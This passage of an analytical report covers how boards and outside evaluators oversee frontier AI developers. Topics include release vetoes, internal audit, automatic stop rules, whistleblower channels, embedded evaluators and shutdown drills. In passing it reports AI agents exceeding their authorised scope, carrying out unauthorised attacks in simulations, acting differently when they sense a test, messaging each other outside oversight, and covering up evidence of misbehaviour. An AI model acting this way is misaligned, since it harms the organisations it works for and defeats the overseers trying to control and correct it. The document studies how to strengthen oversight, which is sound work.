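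The four directors chosen by the trustees could outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees cannot halt a model themselves. They would have to persuade or replace their directors, and the board would then have to instruct or replace the managers. Each step takes time, and a director can still disagree with the trustees who chose them.

The prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on a release. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board on releases. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, was clearer. Under that version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were sufficient, then informed the board and the trust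 before going ahead. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so this arrangement may no longer apply.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release? | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 policy |
| Who above them can stop it? | The Safety and Security Committee, by an explicit power | The board, through its general authority over managers |
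| Who chooses the company's directors? | The nonprofit's board chooses all of them | The trust chooses four of seven, and shareholders elect three |

OpenAI's committee is closer to the decision, and outsiders can at least find out what it is allowed to do. Anthropic's trustees should have fewer conflicts of interest, since they have no financial stake and do not sit on the board they appoint. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, and may have chosen people who care about the company's mission, or people who are unlikely to oppose them.

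### Has anyone used these powers?

OpenAI's committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee also held models back on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no resistance from the company.

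This is the best public evidence that the committee is more than a formality. The mention of a final review also suggests that models normally wait for it, which would make the committee's power closer to an approval right than a veto. But Kolter did not give the dates or reasons outsiders would need to judge the delays. A company may not resist a short delay it half expected, so his testimony cannot show what would happen if the committee blocked an important launch for months.

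The slowdowns of August 2026 are harder to attribute. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level in cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. This rule dated from 2025, and no one had to call a meeting for it to limit what managers could do in 2026.

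However, the rule was incomplete. Not For Private Gain notes that the framework did not yet specify safeguards for critical models, and that OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. Managers had to work out the safeguards while the model's release was on hold. A board that reviewed the framework every year could have noticed the gap in spring, when postponing the release would have been easier.

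Altman himself explained the wider pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman's pause shows that a chief executive can accept a delay that might help a rival. It is weak evidence about the board, since nobody has reported that the directors asked for the pause.

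In late September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it, and CBS News does not say who did. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without a government's involvement, but does not name a person or committee either.

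Under OpenAI's rules, Altman or his delegate most likely made the decision, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The committee may have agreed, pressed for the decision or only heard about it. If managers stopped the model by themselves, they deserve credit, but we cannot learn from the case whether directors could have stopped it against the managers' wishes.

Jain also described a choice that suits a board better than a decision about a single release does. Developers want an agent to stay within its scope and to keep trying when it meets an obstacle, and Jain said there was a trade-off between the two. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but worse at respecting limits. The engineers training the model can measure both tendencies, but they have no special authority to decide how much laziness the company should accept in exchange for fewer breaches. That depends on how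 much the company is willing to risk and how many customers it is willing to annoy.

The decision lost OpenAI a launch just before its annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. It was also limited, since OpenAI will keep using the same underlying model to build later versions of GPT-6. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so the result may not predict what it would do elsewhere. Still, holding back one model doesn't show that the same process was right to release the one before it.

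Jackson argues that no private company should make these decisions, however well it made this one, because its competitors have every reason to release whatever they can. His argument also applies to boards, since a committee that considers only OpenAI's mission can stop OpenAI from releasing a model but has no power over a competitor that takes OpenAI's customers.

### November 2023

OpenAI's board openly opposed its management on 17 November 2023, when it used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had the legal right to do so, and gave their distrust of what he told them as the reason. Nearly all the company's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

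Aghion and Tirole's theory explains only part of this. The directors thought they had poor information, but they did not approve what the chief executive wanted. They lost control because the employees and investors could take away most of what made the company valuable. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk.

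The directors may have made things harder for themselves. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode, and summarised its findings in March 2024. The firm found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important stakeholders. They asked employees to accept the loss of a popular chief executive but offered only one sentence about candour to justify it. With a documented case, they might have kept more support, although employees who were about to sell their shares would have been hard to persuade regardless.

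Boards at other companies have dismissed chief executives who did not return. McDonald's removed Steve Easterbrook in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee, and Boeing removed Dennis Muilenburg a month later, after two crashes had killed 346 people. In both cases the reason was public and easy to understand. Directors who want to stop an AI company before it does serious harm would have no such event to point to, so they would depend much more on whether employees and investors believed them.

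The 2025 restructuring did not remove this difficulty. The nonprofit can now replace the company's directors, but employees can still resign and investors can still sell. A delay of a few weeks gives them much less reason to leave or sell than a dismissal does, which may be why Kolter met no resistance.

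## Which arrangements bring a distant overseer closer?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 because they no longer trusted what he told them, but they had little means of checking it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) found no sign that OpenAI or any other leading developer had a team whose job was to tell the board how far it could rely on managers' reports. Schuett adds that it is hard to know what such a team would have changed in that dispute.

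A team of this kind gives the board better information. Other arrangements speed up corrections or give directors access to expertise they lack.

### Internal audit and the three lines

Many companies divide risk management according to the three lines model, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies to AI developers. The first line is the people who build the product and the managers above them, up to executives such as the chief technology officer. They are responsible for the risks they create. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two, stays independent of the executives and reports directly to the board.

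In the hospital company, the radiologists and their managers would form the first line and the clinical safety officers the second. An internal auditor would check whether the safety officers look at their charts and act on them.

Internal audit brings a board closer mainly by giving it better information. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit tells it whether the method behind that estimate is sound. Auditors can also combine what separate groups know. At OpenAI, an auditor who asked every team what unauthorised internet access it had seen since May might have connected the signs before the Hugging Face attack.

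However, an annual audit would probably have come too late. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as logging and access controls), and of governance, which includes who may stop a release and how warnings reach them. An audit of the model gives the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date fastest. Leading developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit of one model would cover roughly one release in three.

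Governance changes more slowly, so an audit of it is cheaper and stays valid for longer, but it would still miss some failures. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw what the agents were doing and advised letting the test run. An auditor could have found every escalation rule in order and still had no reason to expect that advice.

The EU's Code of Practice also divides responsibility between levels. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to describe who is responsible for assessing and reducing systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts five levels in the Code: the board (or another independent body), the executives, the operating teams and, where a company has them, internal and external assurance providers, who supply evidence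 that the company's controls work. Gomez and colleagues explain that a signatory must make somebody responsible for assessing its risk management and must report the results to the board or a similar body. It can choose an internal team or an outside firm for the assessment, so a company can follow the Code without an internal audit team.

The three lines model is widely used, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said the same, and among those at financial institutions the figure was 96%. There is some research on internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of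 other units, but an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing risk.

Internal audit can fail because executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Auditors traditionally know finance, and few people know both auditing and AI. In other industries, auditors have a reputation for arriving too late. Audits also take up the time of engineers, who may regard them as bureaucracy.

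Critics of the model also argue that extra layers slow escalation and that nobody is really in charge when several people share the role. Both complaints have some merit. If each handover succeeds 80% of the time, adding a fifth delays a warning and lowers its chance of reaching the board from 41% to 33%.

Auditors don't have to add a handover to a warning's route, because they can read the same records as the managers and report to the board separately. To limit confusion about responsibility, a company can name one manager who must act on each kind of problem and have the auditors check that the manager did. Schuett argues that clear roles prevent a common gap, in which two teams each assume the other is handling a risk. The critics are right, though, about a company that requires engineers to get the risk team's agreement before stopping a system.

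### Stopping without asking

An auditor's report is little help against a fault that spreads within hours. A board can instead decide in advance when the system must be stopped, so that the operating team or a program can stop it without asking anyone. This shortens oversight latency by removing escalation and the wait for a decision, though detection takes as long as before.

The Code of Practice has signatories set two kinds of limit in advance. They run extra tests at trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute or a stage of development. They also define risk tiers, describe the safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. A list of each tier's required safeguard and expected date would have shown OpenAI's board the blank entry for critical models well before GPT-6 Astra approached that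 level.

A stop rule is stricter than a trigger for more tests. Take the company from the dashboard example, whose agents complete 1,000,000 runs a quarter and seriously breach their scope in 20 of them. Suppose its board adopts this rule:

*If the monitor records two serious breaches on one day, all agents stop. The head of security may restart them only after explaining both breaches in writing.*

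The company has an average of 20 / 91 ≈ 0.22 breaches a day. If breaches occur independently and λ is the daily average, the chance of two or more on one day is:

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

The table compares a normal day with a day after a bad update that makes breaches ten times as frequent.

| | Normal | After the bad update |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of breaches a day | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Chance that the rule stops the agents that day | 2% | 64% |
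| Chance that it stops them within two days | 4% | 87% |

The rule would probably catch the bad update within two days, whereas a board that meets eight times a year would take more than three weeks on average. But the rule would also cause about two needless stops in a normal quarter, when two unrelated breaches happen to fall on the same day. If the board raised the limit to three breaches, such stops would occur about once every two years, but the chance of catching the bad update on its first day would fall to 38%. Engineers can calculate these figures, but the board has to decide how much lost work it will accept for an earlier stop.

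This rule would miss an agent fleet that had exactly one serious breach every day, even though that adds up to 91 in a quarter, more than four times the normal number. A second limit on the quarterly total would catch this. Neither limit would help against a single breach that nobody can undo, such as the deletion of a database with no backup.

The rule also covers only behaviour that its writers anticipated. It might not have covered the messages that OpenAI's agents left each other in May. However, a rule that stopped any run with forbidden internet access would have applied to other behaviour the same team saw.

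Finally, somebody has to decide whether a breach is serious. Developers' own safety frameworks have included promises to pause when safeguards are inadequate, but Schuett points out that a pause is so expensive that the people involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate. They may follow the procedure without applying the rule in earnest. He suggests that internal auditors check for this by attending the meetings, interviewing staff and reading the documents. Counting breaches with a program leaves less room for persuasion than leaving the decision to a committee, but managers can still change the program's definitions, so the board should approve such changes itself.

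There is some evidence that limits of this kind work. Anthropic's automatic check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers refused, though the company was testing its own product. OpenAI's rule on critical models slowed Astra's development, but whether it prevented any harm is unknown.

When an AI tool is stopped, people need a safe way to keep working. If the department had come to rely on the CT tool's flags to decide which scans to read first, the hospital could not just switch the tool off. Its rule would need to bring back the old practice of reading every scan within the hour, and managers would need enough radiologists on call to do it.

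### Channels around the hierarchy

No advance limit covers an engineer's feeling that an agent has changed. That kind of warning needs a person to hear it, and after four handovers the board hears only about 41% of warnings. Suppose engineers can also write directly to a director, and this channel works with probability 0.3, independently of the usual route. The chance that a warning arrives by at least one route is:

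1 − (1 − 0.41) × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.59

A channel that fails 70% of the time therefore raises the board's chance of hearing a warning from 41% to 59%. Without that channel, the company would have to raise the success rate of every handover from 80% to about 88% to get the same result.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal because the channel's value depends on how often it works when the hierarchy fails. An engineer who is too afraid to tell her team lead may also be too afraid to write to a director. If the channel works only 10% of the time when the hierarchy fails, the total is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.1, or about 47%.

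A reporting channel needs to protect the people who use it from retaliation. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety staff OpenAI dismissed in October, said former colleagues worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed staff and to third parties, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Such a fear can keep people from raising concerns even if it is unfounded.

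California's SB 53 already requires such a channel. Large developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. With quarterly reporting, a warning takes 6.5 weeks on average to reach them, so the channel is better suited to concerns about weak monitoring than to an agent that is already attacking another company. In Europe, the chairs of the group that drafted the Code's safety chapter recommended that the EU's AI Office open its own channel for anonymous communication, which would help employees who trust nobody at the company.

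A direct channel also bypasses the people who filter out false alarms. In the earlier example, engineers raised 1,010 concerns a year, of which 10 were genuine and 1,000 were false. If they sent 30% of each kind to a director, the director would receive 3 genuine warnings and 300 false ones. A part-time director would soon stop reading them carefully.

Schuett proposes internal audit as the contact point because it is independent of managers but still inside the company, so employees can discuss confidential material with it. The auditors could sort the concerns before passing them on, but this adds a handover. If the handover succeeds 80% of the time, the channel's own success rate falls from 30% to 24%, and the board's chance of hearing a warning by either route falls from 59% to 55%. This reduction seems acceptable in exchange for removing most of the false alarms, as long as staff can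 still go straight to a director when their complaint is about the auditors.

Most of the evidence for direct channels to the board comes from cases that lacked one. Boeing's employees allegedly had no way to take safety complaints to the board, and the OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring wrote to executives. If they had sent the same emails to the Safety and Security Committee, the warnings would have reached people who weren't managing a launch. These cases are stronger evidence that a channel is needed than that one would have worked, since a director can read a warning and hand it back to the executive it concerns.

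### Outsiders inside the company

Employees who speak up may risk their jobs, and internal auditors work for the company they check. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators could narrow a board's gaps in information and expertise, because they understand the models and have no product of their own to launch.

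The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page, on which six companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- Controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems without permission.
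- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent board committee that oversees the controls.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and must make sure that the company corrects the problems they find. This resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor added. If the two reports disagree, the directors learn something that neither report would have shown alone. But the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

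The pledges proved hard to carry out. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

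On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment staff (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the fullest account of the agreements.

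| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
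| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has come closer to meeting its pledge. It cannot veto METR's findings and can demand redactions only in narrow categories, and METR may criticise those redactions in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

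OpenAI says its agreements carry out its commitments under the Accord, which is plausible. But they fall short of what Altman promised, as thezvi argues, because the assessors cannot access the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. None of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Its committee probably needs this check most, because directors can write such rules but cannot watch people apply them. A second Transluce project, which both sides intend for early 2027, would be more useful to the committee because it would cover how test results inform release decisions.

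Six people is a small team for a company that produces as many documents as Anthropic, but they don't have to read everything to find common problems. A small random sample of agent records would probably have revealed the message board in July. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team will spend most of its effort just keeping up, and he is right about faults as rare as the ones Anthropic found in its own security tests.

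Small teams have also found weaknesses in AI companies' monitoring. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research also found several. Even if OpenAI is right that its present monitoring would have caught the July attack early, the exercise shows that the monitoring had other weaknesses OpenAI had not found.

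Outsiders can also see inside several companies, which no board can do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from agents they use internally. A joint assessment like this may show that a fault that looks like bad luck at one developer is common to all four.

Outside evaluators with more access can do better work, but they can also leak more, and attackers may find a small nonprofit easier to break into than a large developer. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The companies have discussed having their own staff watch evaluators at work, which would protect secrets but might discourage employees from talking freely.

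### Who controls the auditor's access?

The main objection to outside auditors is that they see only what the company shows them. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around all the safeguards it tested on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the public had only the company's word for this because the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

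Even when a company cooperates with outside reviewers, it supplies most of their evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers a version of its risk report with five passages missing from the public version, the draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Outsiders normally get far less, but Anthropic wrote all of this material.

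Evaluators can also depend on a developer for money. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial and operational independence, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR is in a stronger position because it has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

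Evaluators can publish the limits of their access. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers at least know where the gap is. A company could still keep an embarrassing conversation out of the report, and staff impressions are the soft information a board is least likely to get any other way.

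A second reply is to take the decision about access away from the company. Illinois does part of this with SB 315, which requires developers to undergo audits, though the result still depends on who selects the auditor and what the auditor may demand. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that the law gives bank examiners their access, while METR depends on Anthropic for it.

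A board can also act without waiting for legislation. It has authority over the managers, so a board committee could choose an auditor, set the questions and order staff to cooperate. The auditor would depend on the directors instead of the people whose work it examines. OpenAI's duty to provide its nonprofit with staff and resources should cover an auditor for the Safety and Security Committee. An auditor would not help if the directors preferred not to know, and the public would still need evaluators who can publish their findings.

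### Samples, near misses and stop tests

Directors can improve their own evidence with much less effort by asking to see individual runs as well as averages. A board that sees "99.998% within scope" could ask for a few of the runs behind the figure. Ten runs chosen at random from a million would almost certainly all be harmless, but directors would learn from them what normal work looks like, which they need to know before they can recognise anything odd. Someone outside the operating team should choose the rest of the sample from runs that a monitor flagged or a person stopped.

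Some agent records are millions of words long, so a director would need a guide. An engineer could take the board through one run and explain where she became uneasy. At the bank in Argentina, a loan officer's judgement still counted when the person deciding worked in the same branch. An hour with the engineer gives directors a little of the contact that people in the same branch have. However, it takes meeting time, and one vivid case can mislead directors about the other million cases.

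The records can also be false. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that developers should protect the tools that record it as carefully as their most important security systems. A board that relies on raw samples should ask whether the agents could have altered them.

A board can use near misses to see how much it depends on a particular safeguard. Suppose an automatic check blocks 300 attempted breaches in one quarter and misses 20. In the next quarter, with the same number of runs, it blocks 600 and misses 20. A dashboard that counts only successful breaches shows no change, and the share of attempts blocked has risen from 94% to 97%. But the agents are attempting nearly twice as many breaches, so if the check failed for a week, the damage would be about twice as great. The board might reasonably ask what had changed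 in training.

The board could ask for a similar figure about the people who review the system's work. Auditors could plant known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and withdraw them before release. If they plant 40 in a quarter and the reviewers catch 30, the reviewers' catch rate is 75%. With only 40 cases, the true rate could be between about 60% and 90%, but this is still much better evidence than the reviewers' own confidence.

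A board's most direct test is to have the system stopped. A committee's chair could choose a day without telling the operating team, ask the company to stop all its agents, and have an auditor time the shutdown and look for any still running. Gomez and colleagues similarly favour audits of working systems, because they show whether controls work in live use and not only in a prepared test.

OpenAI was slow to shut down the model in July and at first overlooked one version of it. A stop test in the spring might have shown that the company had no complete list of what was running.

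A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop procedure works. A procedure that fails 30% of the time has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of passing four quarterly drills in a row. A failed drill is more informative, because the company can find the cause before a real emergency. Drills also interrupt service to paying customers, so managers will want to limit them to part of the system. A partial drill would cost less, but it would miss any version left off the list.
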